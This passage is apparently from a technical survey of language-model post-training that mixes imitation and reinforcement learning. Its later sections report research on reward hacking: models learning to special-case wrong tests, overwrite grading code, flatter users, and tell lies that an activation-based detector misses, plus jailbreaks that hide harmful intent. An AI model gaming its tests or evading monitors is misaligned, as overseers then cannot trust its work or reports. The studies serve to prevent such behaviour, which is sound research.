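CHORD-μ's answers were almost exactly as long as DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which averaged 6,132 tokens. The separate loss kept the expert's rewards out of the baseline, but the policy still took on the expert's style. The token weights prevented this, and results outside mathematics were also much better with them.

Zhang and colleagues report lower scores for LUFFY (52.8 on AMC and 14.3 on AIME 2025), but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate loss. LUFFY also weights tokens differently and can train only on problems that have expert solutions, and here it had fewer than half as many of those as in its original experiments. When *MOER* tested the two losses within the same training method, the difference was small.

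### Weights that follow entropy

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses separate losses for expert solutions and the policy's own rollouts, but the baseline is only partly separate. Each expert solution is used in both an SFT loss and a reinforcement learning term like LUFFY's, with an advantage computed over a group that pools expert solutions and rollouts. The loss for the policy's own rollouts uses rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline.

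Two weights depend on the policy's entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H},\qquad w_{\text{RL}}=0.1\,e^{H}$$

The SFT weight shrinks as the policy becomes more uncertain (as its entropy rises), because Fu and colleagues expect mismatched text to do the most damage then. The weight on the policy's own correct rollouts shrinks as entropy falls. Rewarding those rollouts tends to reduce variety, so the smaller weight slows an entropy collapse. At an entropy of 0.2, the weights are 0.41 for SFT and 0.12 for correct rollouts. At an entropy of 1, they are 0.18 and 0.27. Wrong rollouts always have a weight of 1, so the policy learns much more from them than from correct rollouts at both entropy levels.

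With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SRFT averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 55.1 when Fu and colleagues fixed the SFT weight at 1, and to 56.2 when they fixed the weight on correct rollouts at 1. They conclude that adapting to entropy helps, but the fixed weights were also much larger than the ones they replaced. Normally the SFT weight never exceeds 0.5, and the weight on correct rollouts reaches 1 only at an entropy of 2.3. A constant SFT weight of 0.3 might have done just as well. Fu and colleagues did not test separate baselines or try removing only the SFT loss.

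### A separate branch

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates guided and ordinary samples from sampling onward. Its tasks, such as creative writing and health advice, have no single right answer. A grading model checks each response against a list of weighted criteria (a rubric), and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets.

One branch is ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The other uses those rollouts to decide what help to give:

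1. The trainer multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of rollouts that missed it. A criterion with weight 3 that six rollouts missed gets a priority of 18, and one with weight 5 that two missed gets 10.
2. It adds the five criteria with the highest priority to the prompt, and the policy writes eight more responses.
3. It scores these on the whole rubric and keeps only those that beat the average of the ordinary rollouts.
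4. It removes the criteria from the prompt and trains the policy to write the remaining responses without them.

A guided response's weight is its reward minus the mean reward of the ordinary rollouts, divided by the standard deviation of those rollouts' rewards. If the ordinary rollouts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a guided response that scores 0.62 has a weight of 1.2. The trainer caps the weight at 5 so that it doesn't become very large when the ordinary rewards are nearly identical. Although this calculation uses the ordinary rollouts, the guided responses never affect the GRPO advantages.

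The guided loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log\frac{p}{p+0.1}$. Hou and colleagues show that its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by $0.1/(p+0.1)$. This weight is 0.91 for a token with probability 0.01, 0.5 at 0.1, and 0.1 at 0.9. The formula starts from LUFFY's shaping function, but taking the logarithm changes the weighting so that the least likely tokens get nearly the full SFT gradient. The guided loss is multiplied by 0.05 for writing and chat and by 0.01 for health and science.

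Guidance should end when it stops adding much reward. Hou and colleagues use a preliminary run to track the difference in average reward between guided and ordinary samples, and they schedule the switch to GRPO alone near the point where that difference levels off. For the 14B model, they switched at step 80 in writing and step 60 in health. The table shows how the timing affected that model's average score on three health benchmarks.

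| Guidance ends at step | Average |
|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 70.9 |
| 20 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.0 |
| Never | 71.1 |

Guidance helped when it lasted for any limited period, but permanent guidance gave almost no improvement. A simpler rule, which needs no preliminary run, ends guidance once the training reward has risen by 0.1. With the 4B model, it matched the manual choice in writing (59.5 against 59.4) and beat it in science (64.5 against 63.1). The rule doesn't check whether guided responses are still better, so it could end guidance too early on a task where ordinary training progresses quickly at first.

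RISE-RL also provides the most direct test of separation. Hou and colleagues compared it with a version that generated guidance in the same way but put guided and ordinary responses into one group with one objective. The separate version scored higher on all four writing and health benchmarks. However, the combined version changes both the baseline and the loss, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters.

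They also reproduced RuscaRL, an earlier method that mixes responses written with and without rubric hints in one group. In two settings they examined closely, its reward collapsed when most of the hints disappeared after about 100 steps, and never fully recovered. They suggest that optimising both kinds of response jointly contributed to the collapse. Reward would probably fall somewhat even with separate losses, because responses written with hints score higher.

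RISE-RL scored higher than ordinary GRPO with the same rubrics, by an average of 1.3 points over eight benchmarks with the 4B model and 3.3 points with the 14B model. A guided step takes nearly twice as long as an ordinary one. In the 4B writing run, RISE-RL led by 1.2 points when GRPO had about the same total training time.

### Separate training steps

Training can also alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReLIFT, which runs ordinary GRPO and stores each problem on which all eight rollouts fail in a buffer, along with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. When the buffer holds a full batch, the trainer takes one SFT step on it, with a small entropy bonus, and then returns to GRPO. SFT steps are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy fails on fewer problems.

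An earlier experiment motivated this design. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with either SFT or reinforcement learning and sorted 1,000 test questions by how often the original model had solved them. SFT did better on questions the original model had failed in all eight attempts. Reinforcement learning did better on the easy and medium ones, where SFT made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly. Restricting SFT to the hardest problems should therefore keep most of its benefit and avoid some of the damage.

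LUFFY also imitates less on easier problems, but gradually, whereas ReLIFT imitates at full strength after a complete failure and not at all otherwise.

On six benchmarks, ReLIFT averaged 52.6, compared with 50.9 for LUFFY and 46.9 for GRPO. It used about 8,600 expert solutions instead of 46,000 and took 29% less computing time than LUFFY. Ma and colleagues also tried three other schedules:

- an SFT step after every GRPO step, on the same problems
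- an SFT step after every eight GRPO steps, with the same number of expert solutions as ReLIFT
- ReLIFT's own timing, but with problems that the policy could sometimes solve

The first schedule collapsed quickly, even though it kept imitation steps completely separate from the others. The other two schedules led to lower accuracy and longer answers. The amount of imitation and the choice of problems mattered, and separating the steps wasn't enough.

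Another of their comparisons seems to test the use of separate steps more directly. GRPO with an SFT loss added at every step averaged 48.6, four points below ReLIFT. It also used more than five times as many expert solutions, so the amount of imitation differed too. The result is doubtful, because the published table gives this model and the SFT model identical average answer lengths on all six benchmarks and identical accuracy on three. Two separately trained models would almost never agree so closely, which suggests a copying error.

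### Switching prompt by prompt

A trainer can make the same choice for each prompt without a buffer. *SuperRL* (2025) uses SFT on a stored solution when every rollout for a prompt gets zero reward, and reinforcement learning otherwise. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), has an adjustable threshold. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), HPT uses SFT if the average reward across a prompt's rollouts is at or below the threshold, and reinforcement learning if it is above.

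With a threshold of zero successes, switching to imitation of the expert loses no information from ordinary rollouts, because GRPO gets no update from a group of failures. A higher threshold discards some of the most informative groups. With a threshold of one success in eight, the trainer would imitate the expert instead of reinforcing the single correct rollout, which would have had an advantage of +0.875.

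The switch is also noisy, because it depends on only a few rollouts. A policy with a 10% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so it would imitate the expert that often even with a threshold of zero. With a threshold of one success in eight, it would do so 81% of the time. At a success rate of 30%, the figures are 6% for a threshold of zero and 26% for a threshold of one.

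*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* justifies switching between SFT and reinforcement learning by treating both as gradients for one objective, with different trade-offs between bias and variance. It reports that its switching method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), beat both fixed mixtures and SFT-then-RL. These results show that adapting the amount of imitation can help, but they don't test whether the two updates need to be separate. A fairer test would give each prompt the same amount of imitation and vary only whether the expert text shared a group with the rollouts.

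### One set of weights

However the trainer separates the samples, they all change the same network. Suppose it takes a small step with gradient $g_1$ from GRPO and then one with gradient $g_2$ from SFT. With a step size of $\eta$ and plain gradient descent, the parameters end up at

$$\theta-\eta\,g_1(\theta)-\eta\,g_2\big(\theta-\eta\,g_1(\theta)\big)\approx\theta-\eta\,\big(g_1(\theta)+g_2(\theta)\big)$$

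Alternating between the losses differs from adding them by a term of order $\eta^2$, so the two methods are almost the same over short periods. If the expert's style conflicts with the policy's, alternating doesn't remove the conflict, which may be why ReLIFT collapsed when SFT followed every GRPO step.

Separation also doesn't make the expert's text more likely under the policy. Suppose a solution depends on a step that the policy would take once in 1,000 attempts. Keeping the expert's success out of the baseline doesn't change that probability, and a group of eight ordinary rollouts will contain the step less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the step works for this policy until imitation has made it more common. At a probability of 10%, 57% of groups would contain it. The guided loss must be strong enough to raise the probability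 that far, but CHORD-φ's token weights nearly remove its effect on the rarest tokens.

Giving the guided loss more weight can bring back the risk that separation was meant to control. In RISE-RL, the policy writes its own guided responses, which should make them less off-policy than an expert's. But when Hou and colleagues raised the coefficient of the guided loss from 0.05 to 0.1, creative-writing scores dropped sharply early in training and only partly recovered.

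## Can guided sampling keep a model from learning bad behaviour?

Guided sampling can keep a model from learning some kinds of bad behaviour, at least in small experiments. In the methods for hard problems, the policy earned no reward and guidance helped it find some. Here the policy already earns reward, but partly by exploiting a flaw in how the trainer calculates it. Guidance changes which behaviour the update reinforces and which prompt the policy associates with that behaviour. When the reward is accurate, though, the same guidance seems to slow learning.

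### Sampling under one prompt, training under another

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, leave the flawed reward alone and change the prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. The trainer adds an instruction that discourages the misbehaviour, and the policy answers.
2. The trainer scores the answers with the flawed reward, as usual.
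3. It replaces the instruction with one that permits or even requests the misbehaviour.
4. It updates the policy as if the answers were replies to the new prompt.

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the vowels in a word. The prompt lists three tests, one of which wrongly expects 4 for "banana", which has 3 vowels. The reward is the number of tests passed. A correct function earns 2, while a function that returns 4 for "banana" and counts correctly otherwise earns 3. If two of eight rollouts cheat this way and the other six are correct, the mean reward is 2.25. Each cheat then has an advantage of +0.75 and each correct function has −0.25, so ordinary training teaches the policy to cheat.

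In recontextualization, the policy writes functions under an instruction to produce general solutions and never hard-code the tests. Before training on these functions, the trainer replaces that instruction with one to do anything that passes the tests. Most of the functions are correct, so imitating them teaches the policy to write correct code even when the prompt allows cheating. If a function does cheat, the policy learns it as a response to a prompt that allows cheating, which should make the policy less likely to cheat without such a prompt.

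In principle, only the contrast between the prompts matters, so one of them can be neutral. The first lesson also depends on the training algorithm. Three of the experiments below fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which reinforces correct functions. Under GRPO, a group of eight correct functions would all score 2, so they would produce no update.

### The importance ratio with two prompts

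Let $d$ be the discouraging instruction and $a$ the permissive one. If the trainer uses GRPO, the importance ratio for a token is

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,a,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})}$$

This is the ratio from Guide, except that the numerator now has an added instruction too.

An exact off-policy correction over the whole answer would defeat the purpose of recontextualization, because the expected update would then be the same as in ordinary training with the permissive prompt, where the policy cheats freely and earns reward for it. Recontextualization works only because the training data contain good behaviour more often than the policy would produce it under the prompt used in the loss. Other methods try to limit the bias this causes.

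Token ratios correct only part of this difference, and they interact badly with clipping. Suppose the token that begins the special case for "banana" has probability 0.02 under the discouraging prompt and 0.5 under the permissive one, for a ratio of 25. The token that begins a correct function might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, for a ratio of 0.5. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removes the first token from the update when its advantage is positive, and the second when its advantage is negative. Those two updates would teach the policy to cheat, so clipping alone could prevent some of the damage, regardless of what the instructions mean.

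### Four kinds of cheating

**Overfitting to evaluation criteria.** Each prompt contains a writing task and describes a crude measure of the answer's quality, such as its length or the number of keywords. A language model scores the answers on that measure alone, and this score is the reward. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 answers to each prompt, and Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. Ordinary training made the model game the measure more often. Recontextualization reduced gaming below its original level, on average over five training runs.

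The contrast between the prompts was essential. When the sampling and training prompts were the same, gaming increased whether both were neutral, both encouraged it or both discouraged it. When the contrast was reversed, so that the model saw an instruction to cheat only during sampling, training strongly induced cheating even with perfect labels. If a hint is removed before the update, the policy may therefore also learn whatever else the hint encouraged.

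A general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one that described the particular cheat. This is useful because developers often suspect that a reward has flaws without knowing what they are.

**Special-casing tests.** This experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, the first always wrong, as in the vowel example. The model was again GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned on its highest-scoring solutions. Ordinary training increased the share of solutions that passed the wrong test. Forbidding special cases during sampling and permitting them in the training prompt gave the best results.

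Part of the benefit comes from sampling fewer cheats. If the policy cheats 25% of the time, the best of eight solutions is a cheat 90% of the time. If the instruction cuts cheating to 2%, that share falls to 15%. Recontextualization also improved behaviour when training used one solution per problem, without selecting by reward. Some of the effect is therefore ordinary distillation, in which the policy learns to behave as if the discouraging instruction were always there.

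A policy that can edit the code that grades it may overwrite the evaluation function instead of solving the task. Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented the policy from learning this behaviour.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies inoculation prompting, a different remedy for a similar weakness. The policy has to write an arithmetic expression but can also tamper with the file that checks it. During training, the prompt ends with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly", which is left out during testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost 100% of the time with the sentence and hardly ever without it. The policy still learns to cheat, and because inoculation prompting ties the cheating to a particular prompt, a similar sentence from a user might bring it back.

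**Sycophancy.** Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in three rounds, each time sampling answers and fine-tuning on the best ones. The reward was an answer's quality plus a quarter of its sycophancy score, so flattery could make up for a weaker answer. Recontextualization reduced sycophancy on new prompts, and the answers were about as good as those from ordinary training.

It did make the model worse at following instructions. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers meet precise constraints such as a word limit, and AlpacaEval, which measures their general quality.

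| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these rounds | – | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discourages sycophancy | Neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discourages sycophancy | Requests sycophancy | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral | Requests sycophancy | 55.5 | 29.3 |

All three contrasts lowered IFEval scores by about two points compared with ordinary training, probably because the policy trains on answers that don't do what the prompt asked and may learn to follow instructions less closely. Only the versions that requested sycophancy also reduced general quality somewhat. In the experiment with evaluation criteria, the effect on IFEval was also small, and there was no consistent change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Trained models were also harder to make misbehave on request. This is usually welcome, but it can hinder developers looking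 for loopholes in a training environment.

### The cost when the reward is accurate

Off-policy answers may also slow down legitimate learning. An earlier experiment on deception gives some idea of how much. A detector uses the policy's internal activations to catch lies. Honest answers score 1, lies that the detector catches score −1, and lies that it misses score 2. A reward model learns from these scores, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then trains with GRPO against the reward model. If the detector catches 70% of lies, a random lie scores −0.1 on average, so lying scores higher than honesty only if the policy learns which lies the detector misses.

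With this weak detector, recontextualization reduced deception and gave the highest true reward, which counts a deceptive answer as zero. It also did better than the reinforcement learning version of inoculation, which is ordinary training with the instruction to lie.

The result is weaker evidence for the method than it first seemed. The importance ratio often fell outside the clipping limits, so many answers contributed nothing to the update. The researchers got comparable results when they imposed a similar pattern of ratios on ordinary training, or recontextualized with random instructions. They still think the meaning of the prompts matters, but they now recommend a different ratio. The natural choice puts the training prompt in both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio then starts at 1 and clipping works normally, but nothing corrects for the change of prompt.

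With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the reward was nearly accurate and ordinary training did better.

| Training | Deceptive answers | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Neutral sampling prompt, training prompt requests lying | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

Recontextualization achieved about four fifths of the gain in true reward. The shortfall is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. This is a serious drawback because developers seldom know how accurate a reward is. If the reward is accurate, they lose some of the gain for protection they didn't need.

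The researchers accept that recontextualization can slow learning, but they point out that the training reward still rose a great deal. With the weak detector, it rose more than it did with the usual alternative, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent deception. That comparison used the old ratio, so clipping may have contributed to the difference. They also warn that the protection might wear off in long runs if the policy starts to behave the same way under both prompts, although they haven't seen this happen.

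### Changing only the suspicious samples

The trainer could reduce this drawback by recontextualizing only the answers that a classifier flags as possible misbehaviour. The other answers would keep their original prompt and stay on-policy. This is a form of separation in which the trainer sorts samples by their content rather than by how it generated them.

The main difficulty is that the classifier may also struggle to detect a flaw that the reward misses. Any cheating answer the classifier misses still earns a high reward under the ordinary prompt, so the policy could learn to cheat more subtly. A low threshold for flagging answers would help. Suppose 10% of answers cheat and the classifier flags 95% of those, along with 30% of the honest answers. The trainer would change the prompt for 36.5% of the answers, and fewer than 1% of the remaining answers would be cheats.

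Penalising flagged answers encourages the policy to hide its cheating from the classifier. Changing the prompt has the advantage that a flagged answer keeps its reward, but under a prompt that calls for cheating. The researchers have tried this only in initial experiments, which didn't settle whether it avoids the usual problems of training against a monitor.

The choice of baseline would matter a lot. In the vowel example, suppose the trainer moves the two cheats to a permissive prompt but still compares all eight rollouts with their common mean of 2.25. The six correct functions keep an advantage of −0.25 under the ordinary prompt, so the update makes correct functions less likely there and cheating more likely. On average, a fraction $p$ of the original push towards cheating remains, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that cheat. Comparing the correct functions only with one another removes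 this remaining push. Using a common mean was nearly harmless for ordinary rollouts in methods like LUFFY because the trainer kept all of them, good and bad.

### Starting from unsafe reasoning

Safety training can also start the policy from bad reasoning and reward it for recovering. Models that reason before answering tend to continue the line of thought they start with. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested a Llama-8B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It answered 57.8% of harmful requests safely. That share fell to 45.1% when its reasoning had to begin with 200 words from a less safe model, and rose to 71.2% when those words came from a safer model.

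RECAP starts half of the safety-related training rollouts from a prefix of flawed reasoning that another model wrote. The prefix leads towards complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The policy writes the rest and earns reward only if its final answer is safe for a harmful request or helpful for a harmless one. The loss covers only the policy's own tokens. RECAP works like POPE, except that the policy has to overcome the prefix instead of being helped by it.

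The table compares RECAP with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same training prompts. The first three columns show how often the Llama model's answers were safe, and the fourth shows how often it helped with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

| Training | Harmful requests | Same, with unsafe prefix | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests (XSTest) | MATH-500 |
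|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

The large gain on jailbreaks is the most interesting, because those tests used no prefix. RECAP also avoided DAPO's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

When every harmful training request came with a prefix, the model didn't learn to begin reasoning safely by itself, and it was less safe than when only a moderate share had one. Longer prefixes generally helped more, up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness fell. Safe prefixes gave worse results than no prefixes. A safe prefix already contains the decision that the reward measures, so the model could earn its reward by following it and never practised correcting a mistake. Good prefixes help in mathematics because the hard part of the problem is still to come.

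Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that another model's mistakes are not the ones the policy will make, so they take their prefixes from the policy itself. A guard model labels each token of the policy's reasoning as safe or unsafe. After two unsafe labels in a row, the trainer cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores the prefix in a buffer, which discards its oldest entries when full. The trainer later asks the policy to continue from the prefix and, as in RECAP, computes the loss only on the new continuation. The prefixes are slightly out of date by then, but they are much closer to the policy's own writing than RECAP's prefixes are.

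The table shows the percentage of safe answers on Fortress, a set of adversarial requests.

| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

With the two distilled models, the three methods' results were much closer together on direct harmful requests. Against an attack that hides harmful intent in plausible reasoning, Self-ReSET was safe only 23.5% of the time with the Qwen-7B model and 37% with the Llama model, though still far more often than RECAP (2% and 10.5%).

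These results favour training on the policy's own mistakes, but the methods differ in more than who wrote the prefix. Self-ReSET cuts each prefix where the reasoning first becomes unsafe, and it uses stored prefixes whenever the buffer has any, so the amount of recovery practice also differs. RECAP's lack of improvement on Qwen3-8B also conflicts with the original results. Peng and colleagues found a gain of about 10 points on Fortress with Qwen3-4B, whether the prefixes came from a Qwen or a Llama model.

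Both methods reward the final answer and ignore the reasoning that led to it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade et al., 2026) retrained an 8B Qwen3 model with RECAP and attacked it with unsafe prefixes. 99.4% of its final answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its reasoning was, up slightly from 53.4% before retraining. RECAP raised the share of safe reasoning much more in a 14B model, from 32.9% to 70.9%.

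Their own method, SARA, starts from similar prefixes but gives half of the reward for the reasoning:

$$R=\tfrac12R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)+\tfrac12R_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it, and $N$ is the total number of sentences. If 5 of 20 sentences come before that one, the policy keeps 75% of the reasoning reward. Under attack, the 8B model's reasoning was safe 75.1% of the time with SARA, and its answers were safe 97.4% of the time. Guidance can lead the policy to practise recovery, but the reward determines what counts as recovering. The comparison favours SARA somewhat, because its reward uses the same kind of judgement about reasoning as the test.

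### The cost of off-policy safety data

Supervised safety training often makes a model worse at other things, an effect that researchers call the safety tax. One suspected cause is that the example answers come from another model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue in May 2026 that there is a second cause: SFT imitates fixed texts, even if the model wrote them itself. They compared three methods on prompts from the same source:

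- SafeChain uses SFT on answers from a 70B model.
- ThinkSafe uses SFT on the model's own answers, sampled with an instruction to refuse harmful requests and filtered for safety.
- OPSA, their own method, lets the model answer without any instruction. A frozen copy of the model sees the same text with a safety instruction in its prompt, and the model learns to match the copy's probabilities for each next token.

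For a harmful request $x$ and safety instruction $c$, OPSA's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. In practice, the loss mixes both directions of the KL divergence equally. Harmless requests use a different instruction that encourages helpful answers. This is on-policy distillation and not reinforcement learning, but it solves the same problem as recontextualization in another way. Recontextualization moves text from one prompt to another, whereas OPSA leaves the text where the policy wrote it and transfers only the probabilities.

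The table shows results averaged over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Harmful answers and unnecessary refusals both lower the safety score, and the reasoning score covers mathematics, science questions and programming.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

SFT on another model's answers lowered reasoning scores by 4.5 points, SFT on the model's own answers lowered them by 3.5, and OPSA lowered them by only 0.4. The smallest model's score fell the most, from 51.7 to 39.1 with SafeChain, 44.3 with ThinkSafe and 48.0 with OPSA. Switching to the model's own answers therefore prevented much less of the loss than changing the training method did.

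Fu, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method distributes training across the answer's tokens. On harmful requests, the safety instruction changes the copy's probabilities most in the first ten tokens of the answer, and much less after about thirty. The early tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. OPSA's loss is small wherever the two sets of probabilities already agree, while SFT trains on every token of the answer equally.

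The experiment doesn't prove that on-policy sampling is responsible for OPSA's gains over ThinkSafe. OPSA also learns from the copy's whole distribution at each step, while ThinkSafe learns from a single sampled token. OPSA's safety instruction was chosen from 30 candidates because it most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. More than half of the reasoning gain over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems. A fairer test would also use the frozen copy's probabilities when training the model on fixed texts.

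The safety gains were largest against attacks that force the model to begin with an unsafe phrase, although OPSA's training included no such prefixes. None of these attacks succeeded against the 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when an attacker kept rewriting the request in response to the model's answers.

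## Does mixing beat imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards?

Mixing did worse than SFT-then-RL in the most careful comparison, which Limozin and colleagues published in April 2026. They found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines used to evaluate several mixed methods. With the bugs fixed, SFT-then-RL had a higher average score in mathematics than all five mixed methods they considered, which imitate expert solutions during reinforcement learning. Methods based on hints and corrections have mostly done better against SFT-then-RL, but the SFT stages in those comparisons were small or poorly documented.

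### Two bugs in the baseline

A GPU often can't hold a whole training batch, so the trainer splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more memory by moving the optimizer to the computer's main processor. A change in September 2024 introduced an error in this mode. The library copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the main processor, so the optimizer never received the rest.

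Suppose eight GPUs split a batch of 64 solutions, and each processes one solution at a time. Each GPU computes eight gradients, but the optimizer gets only the first from each. The update then uses only 8 of the 64 solutions, and no error message appears.

The second bug affects the loss, which should be an average over all the response tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF, the framework Yan and colleagues used for SFT, averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch contains 1,000 tokens and another contains 4,000, each token in the first gets four times the weight of a token in the second. The method came from pretraining code, where mini-batches all contain the same number of tokens and the two averages are equal.

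The optimizer bug affected only the SFT models that the mixed methods were compared with, and SFT-then-RL started from those models. The mixed methods run in a different framework, verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The averaging bug was less one-sided, since early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT.

To measure the damage, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each combination of fixes. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

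| SFT version | Average |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 |

The close match between the last two rows is good evidence that the fixes are right. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since adopted the optimizer fix.

But the bugs don't explain the whole difference from the published baseline. Yan and colleagues' SFT model averaged 44.4 on these six benchmarks, almost four points below the version with both bugs. Different hardware may account for some of that gap, because the optimizer bug discards more data when the trainer accumulates more micro-batches.

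SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a poorly tuned SFT stage with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, the average fell from 53.8 to 48.3, about as large a drop as the two bugs caused together. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. The case is less certain for ReLIFT and HPT, because ReLIFT used a framework that the bugs affect but has not released its exact settings, and HPT gives no details of its SFT stage.

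### The corrected results

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues ran three passes of SFT over the 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions that LUFFY uses, then 500 steps of GRPO. They repeated the whole pipeline three times. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the scores for the other three methods from the original papers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
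|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The Qwen mathematics scores cover six benchmarks, and the Llama scores cover five of those six. On Qwen, SFT-then-RL beat SRFT by 3.8 points, and its score varied by only about 0.3 between runs. SFT alone nearly matched the best mixed methods. LUFFY and ReLIFT scored lower in the reruns than in their published results, but this doesn't change the outcome, because LUFFY's published score of 50.1 is still 6.9 points below SFT-then-RL's.

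On Llama, SFT-then-RL scored 22.2 points higher than the best mixed method. LUFFY and ReLIFT never earned more than 30% of the possible reward during training on Llama, but after SFT the policy earned about 60% from the first step of reinforcement learning. If it solved every prompt 60% of the time, 98% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures. SFT had therefore largely solved the problem that off-policy guidance was supposed to address.

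The Llama comparison isn't perfectly even. Earlier teams gave the model a simplified prompt because it couldn't follow the full one, whereas Limozin and colleagues used the full prompt throughout. The full prompt may have lowered the scores in their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT. But the three methods whose published scores came from the simpler prompt also scored poorly, so the full prompt can't explain most of the gap.

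SRFT still led SFT-then-RL by 2.6 points outside mathematics. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and SFT-then-RL scored 40.6, a difference of 11 or 12 questions. SRFT may well generalise better, but one published score on such a small test is weak evidence of that.

The correction also changes the apparent effect of SFT on abilities outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues' SFT-then-RL baseline averaged 44.8 on non-mathematical benchmarks, 13 points behind LUFFY, and they attributed the gap to rigid imitation. The corrected baseline is about two points ahead. SFT alone still left the model at 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give, but reinforcement learning then raised the score to 40.6.

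### Fifty steps instead of 500

Reaching 57.0 took more computation than the mixed methods used. Limozin and colleagues estimate training computation by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ operations and training on it takes about $6N$. A token in a rollout therefore takes about $8N$ operations, and a token in an expert solution takes about $6N$ because the trainer doesn't have to generate it.

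They also tried a shorter version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning at five times the learning rate. The table lists it with the other runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their paper doesn't give the compute for the 500-step run, but it can be calculated from their formula if answers average 4,200 tokens, the length they assume for the short run.

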